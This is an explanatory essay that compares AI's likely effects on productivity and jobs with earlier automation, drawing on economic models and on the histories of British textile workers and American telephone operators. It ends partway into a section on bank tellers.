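# Does AI's effect on productivity and jobs differ from earlier technology booms?

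## Productivity, displacement and the claim that AI is different

Generative AI systems produce text, code, images or actions on request. They came into wide use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Economists often class AI with electricity and computing as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that many industries adopt and that needs further investment and reorganisation before its benefits appear. Electricity and computing destroyed particular jobs without leaving a large part of the population permanently out of work. People disagree about whether AI will follow the same pattern, partly because they are answering different questions.

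In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil (2026) describes three camps: the "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large share of white-collar labour over roughly a decade, the "patient" expect the change to take several decades, and the "excited" expect AI to create more work than it removes. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, is among the alarmed and has said AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in technology companies, argues in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy* that history favours the optimists and that the "doomers" must offer something better than "frantic handwaving". Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, is not a doomer, but in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026)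 he worries that "unrealistic denials of risks and tradeoffs" will stop people from facing trouble in some parts of the labour market.

AI's expected effects on productivity and jobs depend largely on whether it resembles earlier automation. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, models AI as the latest form of an automation process at least 200 years old, running from the spinning jenny through the steam engine to computer chips. Amodei's reply, as Tawil reports it, is that earlier machines improved over decades, affected particular sectors and left people obvious tasks, such as loading the materials, whereas AI has improved within a few years and threatens junior staff in many fields at once. According to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*, some economists also object to models that treat AI as a single shock, like electricity,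 because the technology may keep improving.

### Three claims that travel together

Arguments about AI and work tend to combine three claims, any of which can be true while the others are false. The first is that AI raises productivity faster than earlier technologies did, the second is that it causes larger or more lasting job losses, and the third is that its benefits exceed its costs.

American productivity grew fast in the late 1990s as the internet spread, without job losses on a national scale. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, points out that unemployment fell low enough to bring healthy wage growth to most workers.

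A technology can also be worth a great deal to its users while contributing little to measured growth. Diane Coyle, a Cambridge economist, gives the example of artificial light in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026). Between the mid-nineteenth and late twentieth centuries, the working time needed to pay for an hour of comfortable reading light fell from three hours to under half a second. Yet electricity generation is only about 2 percent of British GDP today. GDP mostly leaves out consumer surplus, the value people get from a good beyond what they pay for it.

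Output can also rise sharply while a large group loses. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the American economy to 2030 under three sets of assumptions, without assigning them probabilities. It was published through the Anthropic Institute, which is part of an AI developer. In the "modest" scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI, and unemployment rises by a tenth of a percentage point. In the "extreme" scenario, GDP is 32 percent higher, and nearly one in five cognitive workers (managers, professionals, sales and office staff) is unemployed. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent below their path without AI, while wages in all other occupations are 34 percent above it. The productivity claim and the jobs claim both hold in this scenario. Whether the net-benefit claim holds depends on how one weighs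 the gains of workers such as electricians against the losses of office workers, which the model cannot settle.

### What the productivity figures measure

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, after removing inflation. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth left over after counting the growth of labour and capital. Growth accounting connects them:

output growth = TFP growth + (labour's share of income × growth in hours) + (capital's share × growth in capital)

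In an invented economy, labour receives 60 percent of income and capital 40 percent. In one year output grows 3 percent, hours 1 percent, and the stock of machines and buildings 4 percent. Labour accounts for 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points of the growth and capital for 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 points, which leaves 0.8 points of TFP growth. Labour productivity grew by about 2 percent (3 − 1). TFP contributed 0.8 points of that, and the other 1.2 came from more capital per hour worked (0.4 × (4 − 1)), which economists call capital deepening. Real accounts add a term for workers' education, which this example holds constant.

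The split between capital deepening and TFP matters for AI because much AI spending goes on data centres, and heavy investment can raise labour productivity even if TFP barely moves. Many economists treat TFP as the purer measure of technology. The Economic Policy Institute prefers labour productivity, arguing that checkout scanners and office computers reach workers as equipment, so a measure that nets out equipment would miss most of what people mean by technological progress. Business conditions distort both measures, since output per hour also rises when firms run people and machines harder. Frey (2026) uses this point in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* to discount recent American gains.

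Labour productivity is also ambiguous because it is output divided by hours worked, so it can rise when output grows or when hours fall. If an AI tool lets a claims office process 12 claims an hour instead of 10, the office can process 1,200 claims in 100 hours instead of 1,000, or it can process the same 1,000 in about 83 hours and cut staff time by a sixth. Labour productivity rises by 20 percent in both cases.

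Tawil's supermarket checkout example is starker. Four self-service kiosks and one attendant replace four cashiers. If sales stay the same, output per hour worked at the tills quadruples and three jobs go. But if the kiosks cost nearly as much as the wages they save, total factor productivity hardly changes, because the store has only swapped labour for capital. So a technology can eliminate jobs without making anyone much richer.

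### Tasks and the demand for labour

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) sets out the usual framework for this question. It treats production as a set of tasks that firms assign to either people or capital, and a job as a bundle of those tasks. A paralegal, for example, searches case law, drafts letters, files documents and calms anxious clients, and software may take over the searching without affecting the rest.

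Labour demand depends on three effects. The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labour when machines take over tasks that people did. The productivity effect is the rise in demand when cheaper production increases sales and incomes, some of which people spend in other industries. The reinstatement effect is the rise in demand when new tasks appear that people do better than machines, as when firms that used computers needed programmers.

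In this framework, automation always lowers labour's share of the value produced. It may also lower total labour demand, even as it raises productivity, if displacement outweighs the productivity and reinstatement effects. Acemoglu and Restrepo applied the framework to American industry data and attributed slower employment growth in the three decades before their paper to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. That finding predates generative AI, but it shows that the balance among the effects shifts over time, so a favourable balance in one period is weak evidence about the next.

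### When cheaper output adds jobs

The size of the productivity effect within a single industry depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If a tool cuts the labour needed for each unit by 20 percent and the price also falls by 20 percent, then with a constant elasticity ε, sales become 0.8 raised to the power −ε times their old level. Employment is sales multiplied by the labour in each unit.

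- With an elasticity of 0.5, sales rise to 0.8^(−0.5) = 1.118 times their old level. Employment becomes 0.8 × 1.118 = 0.894, a fall of about 11 percent.
- With an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise to 0.8^(−1.5) = 1.398 times their old level. Employment becomes 0.8 × 1.398 = 1.118, a rise of about 12 percent.

The same tool can raise or lower an industry's employment, depending on the price elasticity of demand, ε. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives the general rule that if price equals the wage divided by output per worker, a 1 percent rise in output per worker changes the industry's employment by ε − 1 percent. When ε is 1, the extra sales offset the saved labour and employment doesn't change.

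Bessen uses the rule to explain why the same industry can gain jobs from machinery for decades and then lose them. Output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills hired more workers. When cloth was expensive, most people had unmet uses for it, and each price cut brought in new buyers. Once cloth was cheap and people had plenty of it, further price cuts increased sales only slightly. American mills making broadwoven cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 but only 16,000 in 2011, though Bessen attributes some of the loss to trade.

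AI's effect on jobs therefore depends on how far along that path each service is. The labour economist David Autor thinks demand for health care, education and computer code is almost limitless. Tawil doubts that firms would become twice as litigious if legal services cost half as much. Demand would have to roughly double at that price to keep the same number of lawyers busy.

The example also favours the optimists by assuming that the price falls by the full 20 percent. If labour makes up only 60 percent of the cost of a unit and other costs do not change, the price falls by 12 percent. At an elasticity of 1.5, sales then rise by about 21 percent and employment falls by about 3 percent (0.8 × 1.211 = 0.969). The industry would add jobs only if the elasticity exceeded roughly 1.75. A firm with little competition may keep the saving as profit instead of cutting the price. However, the arithmetic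 covers only one industry and leaves out what customers and owners do with the money they save.

### What exposure does and does not measure

Most studies of AI and jobs begin with exposure, a score for how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or has been observed doing. In a well-known study, researchers at OpenAI, the Wharton School and the Centre for the Governance of AI estimated that over 46 percent of workers could do most of their tasks faster with GPT-4 and the software likely to be built around it. Such figures do not measure job losses, and Tawil treats them as an upper bound on automation.

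Estimates of automation risk depend a good deal on whether they assess whole occupations or individual tasks. Frey and Michael Osborne estimated the risk of computerisation for whole occupations in 2017. Estimates that look at tasks, such as one by Melanie Arntz and colleagues, often imply lower risk, according to the literature review in *The Agentic Economy* (2026). Expertise and pay could also move in opposite directions in two occupations with equal exposure scores. Korinek and colleagues cite work by Autor and Neil Thompson in which automating an occupation's inexpert tasks raises the expertise and pay of the remaining job, while automating its expert tasks lowers both.

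MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two 2024 papers, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, that use the same formula for total factor productivity (TFP) but reach very different results. The formula essentially multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. To illustrate with invented inputs, if AI affects 5 percent of tasks and the average saving is 15 percent, the total gain is 0.75 percent. If it affects 25 percent of tasks and the average saving is 30 percent, the gain is 7.5 percent.

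When demand for an occupation falls, employers can reduce staff by hiring fewer people instead of laying workers off. A firm with 100 clerks, 15 of whom leave each year, can shrink the department by a tenth in twelve months by hiring only five replacements. The people affected are applicants who would otherwise have been hired, so layoff announcements would not show the decline. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) distinguishes another possibility, that employers keep hiring for the same job but redesign its tasks.

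Losses in one occupation also differ from net job loss, which is jobs destroyed minus jobs created across the whole economy. By a16z's count, the United States lost about a million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts after spreadsheets arrived, a net gain of about half a million jobs across the two occupations. These totals don't show that the bookkeepers became analysts.

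### The lump of labour

The lump-of-labour fallacy is the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so any work a machine does leaves less for people. Economists reject it because cheaper production frees money that people spend on other things, which somebody has to make. Farming's share of American employment fell from about a third in the early twentieth century to about 2 percent by 2017 without causing permanent unemployment. a16z calls the fear of AI the same mistake "with updated branding".

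Some fears of AI rest on the mistaken assumption that the total amount of work is fixed. But although the total can grow, it may not grow fast enough, and the people who lost the old jobs may not get the new ones.

The travel agency example from a16z does not show what happened to the agents who left. US travel agency payrolls are about half what they were in 2000, and a16z infers that the agents found work elsewhere because the share of the population in work, adjusted for ageing, is about the same. But that share doesn't track individuals, so it would stay the same if a graduate who started work in 2015 replaced an agent who gave up looking in 2004. The essay adds that average weekly earnings in travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025. Those figures cover only the people working there at the time, and the average would rise even without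 raises if the lowest-paid agents left first.

New work also depends on people spending enough to create demand for it. The Economic Policy Institute's main argument against mass joblessness is that unemployment rises when total spending falls short of what the economy can produce, and that governments can raise spending. In the five recessions before the pandemic, it adds, actual GDP growth fell by 4.6 points on average while the growth of productive capacity slowed by only 0.4, so it attributes the damage to collapsing demand rather than technology. The argument is persuasive about those recessions, but it assumes that capacity grows slowly and predictably, which would not hold in the fastest AI scenarios. Reuters' *Policy bazooka could fend off jobless AI world* accepts the lump-of-labour lesson but warns that fiscal and monetary policy may respond too slowly to short-term disruption.

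Even with ample spending, individual workers can get stuck. Chicago Booth's *Industrial Revolution to AI* describes a talk in which the Chicago economist Erik Hurst asks four questions about any new technology: whether it complements or replaces workers, whether the replaced workers' skills are useful elsewhere, what stands between those workers and the growing sectors, and how fast the change happens. Farm workers displaced by tractors could move into factories with little retraining. Factory workers in recent decades had no industry they could enter as easily, and Hurst estimates that about 2 million men dropped out of the American workforce as manufacturing shrank over the past 25 years. Total US employment grew over the same period.

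## Textile machines in Britain, 1770 to 1850

Machines took over two large British textile jobs. Spinning, which turns raw fibre into yarn, began moving from cottages to factories around 1770. Weaving, which turns yarn into cloth, followed from about 1810. Mechanised spinning made weavers prosperous for a generation, but they then lost most of their income and later their trade.

### Hand spinners

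Before the factories, women and children did most of the spinning. They worked at home on a wheel, fitting the work around harvests and housework, usually for merchants who supplied the fibre and paid for the yarn by weight. In *Origin of the New System of Manufacture* (1828), the cotton manufacturer William Radcliffe described growing up in such a household, where his father wove while the women and boys prepared and spun the fibre.

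The Cambridge historian Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that about 700,000 people, or 8 percent of the British population, spun by hand around 1770. That probably made spinning the largest employment outside farming. Machines that needed far less labor replaced the hand spinners. Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) reports that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work in the early eighteenth century, about 2,000 hours on Samuel Crompton's "mule" of 1780, and about 300 hours on the power-assisted mules of 1795.

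Britain kept no unemployment statistics, so Schneider reconstructs the job losses from more than 200 written sources. In books written around 1770, the travel writer Arthur Young reported spinning in more than half of the places he covered. In 1834 a royal commission on poor relief asked parishes about work for women. Of the 1,563 that replied, 34 percent reported little or irregular work and 14 percent reported none. Among places in both sources, more than 40 percent had spinning in Young's day and none reported it in 1834.

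The comparison is rough, since it sets one traveller's notes beside replies to an inquiry into poverty. Humphries and Schneider (2018) point out in *Stranded spinsters* that grain farms also needed fewer workers by then. But several parishes named the loss of spinning as a cause without being asked about it. *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), an earlier working paper on the same evidence, finds that the damage lasted from the 1780s until at least the mid-1830s.

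Factory spinning paid about twice as much as hand spinning in the 1790s, yet few hand spinners could switch to it. The early mills stood beside fast rivers, often in remote places, while the spinners lived all over the country with husbands and fathers whose work was local. Some mill owners filled the jobs with workhouse orphans instead. Schneider finds that by 1851 the spinning factories employed under 1 percent of the population, and that more than half of those workers were men and boys.

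Handloom weaving employed some former spinners, and Acemoglu and Johnson quote the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, who thought that the growth of trade soon absorbed the rest. That is hard to accept for the whole country, because cotton weaving gained about 200,000 workers between 1780 and 1820, and 700,000 people had been spinning. Many of the spinners worked part-time, so the shortfall in work was smaller than the difference between these figures, but the new looms were also concentrated in the north-west, while spinning had been done everywhere.

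Historians disagree about how much money the spinners lost. Humphries and Schneider (2019), in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, collected more than 2,500 observations of hand spinners' earnings and found that most spinners could barely support themselves even before the machines. Allen (2020), in *Spinning their wheels*, replied that these data have little value for judging the incentive to mechanise and defended higher estimates. If pay was low, each lost job cost a family less, but it could still force them to ask the parish for relief, particularly in the counties where farm wages were lowest.

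### Handloom weavers

Cheap factory yarn increased the demand for hand-loom weavers, and for about twenty-five years there were too few of them. In *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, Allen (2017) estimates that from 1793 to 1817 they earned on average 93 percent more than they would have if their pay had kept its old relation to a building labourer's. Those high earnings helped to bring about the power loom, which replaced the hand-loom weavers.

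William Horrocks patented the first commercially successful power loom in 1802. Averaged over the day, it passed the shuttle across the cloth about 35 times a minute, against 65 for a good handloom weaver. It could still compete because it ran for 12 to 14 hours a day, because the women who tended it earned less than handloom weavers, and because a machine for stiffening the yarn beforehand allowed one woman with an assistant to run two looms. In Allen's cost model, the power loom broke even at 33 passes a minute at the prices of the boom. If weavers had still earned what they did around 1770, relative to labourers, cloth would have been cheaper and the loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute to break even, a speed manufacturers did not reach for roughly another two decades.

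Allen's estimates for the cotton industry show how slowly the old trade gave way:

| Year | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | hundreds | 0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 100,000 | 55% |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 100% |

Handloom weavers' earnings collapsed long before their jobs disappeared. In the series that Acemoglu and Johnson use, which the statistician George Wood compiled in 1910, a weaver's average weekly pay fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. In the standard history of the weavers, published in 1969, Duncan Bythell called the fall in their rates "spectacular". A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a week's earnings would buy. The average across the four foods fell from 281 pounds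 around 1800 to 103 pounds by the early 1820s.

Weavers gave some of this evidence while petitioning for help, so they had reason to exaggerate. But they probably worked longer hours as their rates fell, in which case the drop in weekly pay understates their loss.

Acemoglu and Johnson blame the power loom for the collapse in handloom weavers' pay, but the timing suggests that it was only part of the cause before 1820. Power looms wove at most a tenth of the cloth in those years, while the number of handloom weavers rose by 56,000 because the trade paid well, was easy to learn and needed little equipment. These newcomers probably pushed rates down before the factories did. After 1820, power looms are a much better explanation.

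Employment in the cotton industry as a whole kept growing, as it did in the American mills Bessen describes. Spinning mills, weaving factories and cottages together employed 274,000 workers in 1806 and 366,000 in 1820. The average weekly wage across the industry fell from about 200 pence to 108 over the same period, so job counts alone would not show most of the harm.

Weavers had few better jobs to move to. The historian David Landes stressed that some preferred a poor living at home to factory discipline. But mills mostly hired women and children, and by Bythell's account the mills did not expand enough to draw many weavers away until the 1820s.

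### Engels' pause

Allen (2009) argues in *Engels' pause* that most workers, not just spinners and weavers, failed to prosper. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent, but the average real wage, meaning pay adjusted for the cost of living, rose by only 12 percent. Allen named this period after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book on the English working class described factory owners growing rich while wages stood still. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

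Most of the gap opened after 1800. Allen's annual growth rates, in percent, are as follows:

| Period | Output per worker | Total factor productivity | Real wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03 | 0.89 | 1.61 |

Productivity growth was slow by present standards, even in the fast periods. The famous inventions reached only a few industries at first, and total factor productivity never grew by as much as 1 percent a year.

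The gains went to the owners of capital. Their share of national income rose from about 20 percent in the late eighteenth century to over 40 percent by the middle of the nineteenth. Labour's share fell from about 60 percent to about half, and landowners' share also fell. The profit rate, which is annual profit as a percentage of the capital stock, rose from about 10 percent to over 20 percent.

Allen explains this with a growth model in which capital and labour are poor substitutes. Industrial Britain needed a place in a mill, a house and some share of a street for nearly every new worker, and employers could not easily manage with less. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily capital and labour can replace each other, and Allen puts it at about 0.2 in 1810. At that value, if capital becomes 2 percent scarcer relative to labour, its price relative to labour's rises by 10 percent,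 so capital's income grows by about 8 percent relative to labour's. New technology made capital scarcer relative to labour because it let each worker do the work of more than one, and the added effective labour needed capital too.

Household budgets suggest that workers saved nothing on average, so profits and rents paid for the equipment. In Allen's estimates, capitalists saved 19.6 percent of their income and landlords 13.8 percent. If profits and rents are each 20 percent of national income, saving is 6.7 percent of it (0.196 × 0.2 + 0.138 × 0.2). If profits are 40 percent and rents 10 percent, saving rises to 9.2 percent. By mid-century the capital stock had grown to the size the technology required, and from then on wages grew with productivity.

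Allen set the model's parameters using income shares from only two dates, 1770 and 1860, but the model reproduces the timing of the pause and the recovery. In simulations with a constant population, the pause nearly disappears because there are fewer new workers to equip. Other historians point to the Napoleonic Wars, bad harvests and the Corn Laws, which kept imported grain expensive. Allen treats these as incidental because the model reproduces the pause without them. They may still have made it worse.

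### How far the pause depends on the price index

Charles Feinstein, Gregory Clark and Allen have each built a real wage series for the period. They largely agree about money wages, and they agree that real wages were stagnant until 1815. Their estimates for 1815 to 1851 differ, with real wages rising by 21 percent in Feinstein's series, 25 percent in Allen's and 51 percent in Clark's.

The disagreement is mainly about the cost of living, and bread matters most. Clark at first gave bread only 18.5 percent of a working family's budget, relying partly on a political pamphlet of 1734, while Feinstein gave bread and flour together about 30 percent. Clark later raised his figure. He also estimated bread prices from wheat prices, arguing that recorded bread prices were misleading because the loaves had got worse. Allen used the recorded prices, arguing that the law fixed the quality of the standard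 loaf. Acemoglu and Johnson side with Allen, and the prices people actually paid seem to be better evidence.

The pause is milder in Clark's index, but it is still there. When Allen refitted the model to Clark's wages, it worked almost as well. Clark's stronger claim, that workers gained more than capitalists, also requires national income to have grown more slowly than most historians think. Allen objects that Clark's case for slower growth relies on rents for newly let property, which are higher than what most tenants pay during inflation.

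The choice of price index makes little difference for cotton workers, since handloom weavers' real wages fell steeply between 1806 and 1820 on either one. Whichever index is used, a wage series gives little information about people who lost their work altogether. The 2023 working paper on hand spinning argues that historians of living standards have to account for unemployment.

### The Luddites and the recovery of wages

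Workers attacked spinning machines in the 1770s, and Parliament held an inquiry in 1780 but did nothing for the spinners. The best-known protests began in 1811, when Nottinghamshire stocking knitters broke knitting frames in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. They wanted employers to restore customary rates of pay and to stop using untrained labour to make shoddy goods. Yorkshire cloth finishers and Lancashire weavers joined in, and they objected more directly to the machines. The government sent thousands of soldiers, Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York the following January. In *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd*, Smith presents the Luddites as raising questions about work and community as well as technology.

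Acemoglu and Johnson think wages stayed low partly because workers had less power than factory owners. Fewer than 10 percent of British men could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain together. Factory owners in the same district agreed in practice not to hire workers who had left one another's factories. The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but he changed his position in 1821. Acemoglu and Johnson suspect that the weavers' distress was the reason, though they found no record of the moment he changed his mind.

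In their account, wages eventually rose for two reasons. Railways and heavy industry created new tasks for workers, including design, repair, maintenance and clerical jobs, which became widespread after about 1850. Unions and wider voting rights then helped workers to claim a share of the gains. The first reason amounts to the reinstatement effect and is compatible with Allen's explanation, since new capital and new tasks could easily have arrived together. In the 2017 paper Allen also suggests that new high-productivity jobs were the immediate cause of the rise in wages.

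The political explanation fits the later years better than the earlier ones. Real wages were already growing steadily by the late 1830s, but many urban working men didn't get the vote until 1867. Between 1860 and 1900, wages grew faster than output per worker, and workers' bargaining power may well have contributed. Acemoglu and Johnson do not estimate how much each cause contributed.

Either way, the recovery came late for the people who had borne the losses. A handloom weaver who was 20 in 1806 and earned the average wage would have made 20 shillings a week that year, about 8 at age 34 and just over 6 at 44. That weaver would have been 54 by 1840, when wages were beginning their long rise. The weaver's grandchildren were far better off than weavers had been in the trade's golden age. Recovery took longer for women as a group. By Schneider's account, their paid employment did not return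 to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s.

Whether to expect a delay this long with AI by default depends partly on how typical hand spinning was. Schneider offers it as a warning but also calls it atypical, because few technologies have raised output per worker more than a hundredfold in a job that employed so many people.

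## Telephone operators and bank tellers

Sources on the British textile trades describe parishes, pay rates and household budgets, but they seldom follow individual spinners or weavers after their work disappeared. Twentieth-century American records are fuller. Telephone operators and bank tellers are useful to compare because machines took over the central task of both jobs, connecting calls for operators and handling cash for tellers.

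### The switch to dial telephones

Before telephones had dials, a caller gave a number to an operator, who connected the call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. By 1910 almost all operators were women, most of them young. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, estimate that they made up about 2 percent of America's female workforce in 1920. At AT&T, the company that ran most of the network, up to 40 percent of operators left in a year, so far more women passed through the job than held it at any one time. About 14 percent of white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point.

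Mechanical switching let callers make their own connections by turning a rotary dial, which sent electrical pulses that moved selectors at the exchange. The equipment existed by the 1890s, but for years it was neither cheaper nor better than operators. That changed as cities grew. Each new subscriber could call everyone already connected, so calls passed through more operators and AT&T needed ever more of them. Its engineers recommended machines for large cities from 1917, and by 1940, 60 percent of the telephones in its system had dials. AT&T converted the last manual telephones in 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why the process took nearly a century.

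AT&T's regional companies chose the dates, so similar cities switched years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, but Lowell, another mill town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross found the dates by searching AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They focus on 2,845 cities with 100,000 people or fewer, where the whole city usually switched at once. Of these, 261 switched before the 1940 census.

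Feigenbaum and Gross use difference-in-differences, which compares changes in cities that switched with changes over the same years in cities that did not. If the share of young women in work rises from 40 to 41 percent in cities that switched and from 40 to 43 percent in the others, the method attributes the 2-percentage-point shortfall to the switch. This is valid only if the share would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, which nobody can observe. Larger cities tended to switch sooner, so Feigenbaum and Gross let cities of different sizes follow different trends.

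After a city automated, the number of young operators fell immediately and permanently by 50 to 80 percent. Arora (2026), in *When Covariates Mask Pre-Trends*, agrees that automation cut operator jobs but finds the evidence less robust than it looked. The usual check on such a study is to estimate the "effect" in the years before automation, when there should be none. Feigenbaum and Gross's study passed this check, but they had adjusted for each city's population and its number of working young women in the same census year as the outcome. A growing city gains people and operators together, so the adjustment removed part of the trend that the check was meant to detect. Adjusting for the 1910 values instead shows that operator jobs were rising faster in the cities that were about to automate.

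Arora summarises the difference with a breakdown value, the largest departure from parallel trends that a finding can survive, measured as a multiple of the largest departure before the switch. The value falls from 2.15 to 0.70. Still, an upward trend that continued would have added operators, so it can hardly explain a collapse in their number. Arora's reanalysis covers the number of operators but not what happened to the women.

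### Operators who already had the job

Most women changed their surnames when they married, so researchers who match census records by name usually lose track of them. Feigenbaum and Gross instead used FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people attach census records to pages about their ancestors. A descendant who knows a woman's maiden and married names can link records that name matching would miss. About 35 percent of the operators in the 1920 census had a page, and roughly half of those pages linked to a record in the next census. The two researchers followed 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and another 11,220 from 1930 to 1940.

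They then matched operators with other working women of similar age and family circumstances in the same neighbourhood, and measured the gap between the two groups. The estimated effect is the difference in that gap between cities that switched to dial and cities that did not. A local slump that hurt all working women equally would therefore not count as an effect of the dial telephone. The table gives the results ten years later, in percentage points, by the operator's age at the start.

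| Effect of a switch on the chance of | All ages | 16–20 | 21–25 | 26 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| still being a telephone company operator | −8.1 | −5.0 | −8.3 | −12.0 |
| having any job | −3.6 | −2.8 | −3.2 | −7.5 |

The loss of employment is statistically clear only among women over 25. In that group, employment fell more than half as much as operator jobs did, which suggests that many of the displaced women stopped working. The effect was only 8 points, though the machine removed most of the work, because most operators would have left within ten years anyway. The switch cut an operator's extra chance of still being one a decade later by about a third.

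Few operators found other jobs in the telephone industry, and few moved to switchboards at other employers. Among the women who still worked, a switch to mechanical dialing made a change of occupation or industry about 11 percentage points more likely. Their new occupations also paid about 5 percent less. Because the census did not ask about earnings until 1940, Feigenbaum and Gross assigned each occupation the median pay that women earned in it that year. Their estimate therefore misses pay cuts among women who stayed in the same occupation.

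Censuses taken ten years apart also don't show what happened in between. In 1933 the Women's Bureau of the Department of Labor reported on 78 displaced operators in two cities a year after they lost their jobs. The telephone company had rehired 18 and other employers had hired 33, leaving 27 without a job from either. Many of those with jobs had been unemployed for a time and now earned less.

The family trees are another source of doubt because users mostly add their own ancestors. Women without descendants are therefore probably under-represented, and they may have depended more on their jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross give more weight to the kinds of women the website tends to miss. They also find that a switch did not affect a woman's chance of appearing in the linked sample, so the missing women probably do not explain the result, though they may affect its size.

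### Young women who came after them

To study later cohorts, Feigenbaum and Gross compare whole cities instead of individuals. Among white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the share working as telephone operators fell by 0.66 percentage points after a city switched to dial telephones. The share in any kind of work barely changed, rising by 0.03 points. Marriage and school attendance did not clearly change either.

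This estimate shows no statistically clear effect, but it does not rule out a sizeable one. The standard error is 0.43 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 0.8 points to a gain of about 0.9. That interval includes a loss of 0.66 points, which would equal every operator job that disappeared. Feigenbaum and Gross report that they can exclude a loss of that size only at slightly above the 10 percent significance level. The data favour the view that later cohorts found other work, but do not prove it.

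The occupations that grew lend it some support. Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.51 percentage points, while the share rose by 0.52 points for typists, stenographers and secretaries, 0.81 for restaurant workers and 0.12 for beauty parlour workers. Some occupations had to gain because the shares add up to 100%, but if the would-be operators had spread across the other occupations in proportion to their size, secretarial work would have gained only about 0.18 points and restaurant work 0.06.

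Some of these jobs were worse. Women aged 21 to 25 moved largely into secretarial work, and the typical pay of their occupations hardly changed. Those aged 16 to 20 went mostly into restaurant work, and the typical pay of their occupations fell by about 2 percent. Feigenbaum and Gross found no clear drop in actual wages in the 1940 census, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a change of 10 percent in either direction.

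They explain the new jobs largely by elimination. Telephone companies usually raised their rates after a switch, so cheaper service did not create the demand, and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. The productivity effect was therefore close to nil. They favour the reinstatement effect because most of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that had not employed such workers before. A doctor who began to hire a stenographer for patients' notes would be an example. Restaurant work does not follow this pattern. Office work was also expanding across the country, with the share of working women outside farming who had white-collar jobs rising from about 20 percent in 1900 to nearly half by 1950, so young women who could not get jobs at the exchanges had other work open to them.

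In the cities hit hardest at the start of the Great Depression, young women's employment did fall after a switch. It also held up less well in cities dominated by manufacturing, which mainly hired men. The Depression result fits the Economic Policy Institute's view that displaced workers need enough total spending in the economy to find new work.

A comparison between cities cannot detect effects that spread equally to all of them, and this one covers an occupation that accounted for about 2 percent of young women's jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross note that modern technologies may affect far more workers, but they expect most automation today to arrive more slowly than a telephone switch did, giving young people time to choose other careers. People who share Amodei's alarm dispute that the change will be so gradual. The office work they expect AI to take over would include the kind of secretarial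 job that many would-be operators took instead.

### What the national totals leave out

A simple count of telephone operators would have shown almost none of this. The census figures below come from Feigenbaum and Gross, and the second row applies their percentages to their totals.

| | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators in the telephone industry | 73,000 | 134,600 | 182,000 | 152,700 |
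| Of these, white American-born women aged 16–25 | 52,400 | 92,200 | 107,800 | 42,500 |
| Operators at other employers | 2,400 | 5,700 | 22,800 | 41,200 |

The United States had about 38 percent more telephone operators in 1940 than in 1920, after two decades of automation, but young women's share of those jobs fell by more than half. Long-distance calls and emergencies still needed people, and the companies kept older, more experienced women for them. The network was also growing, so cities that still used switchboards could hire operators while others cut them. By 1930 thousands of exchange jobs had already gone, but an observer looking at the totals could have concluded that the machines were harmless.

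### Cash machines and bank branches

Optimists more often cite bank tellers, whose numbers grew as cash machines spread. American banks installed their first cash machines in the 1970s and began adding them faster in the mid-1990s. According to the economics blog econlife (2015), the number of machines rose from 60,000 to 352,000 between 1985 and 2002, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000.

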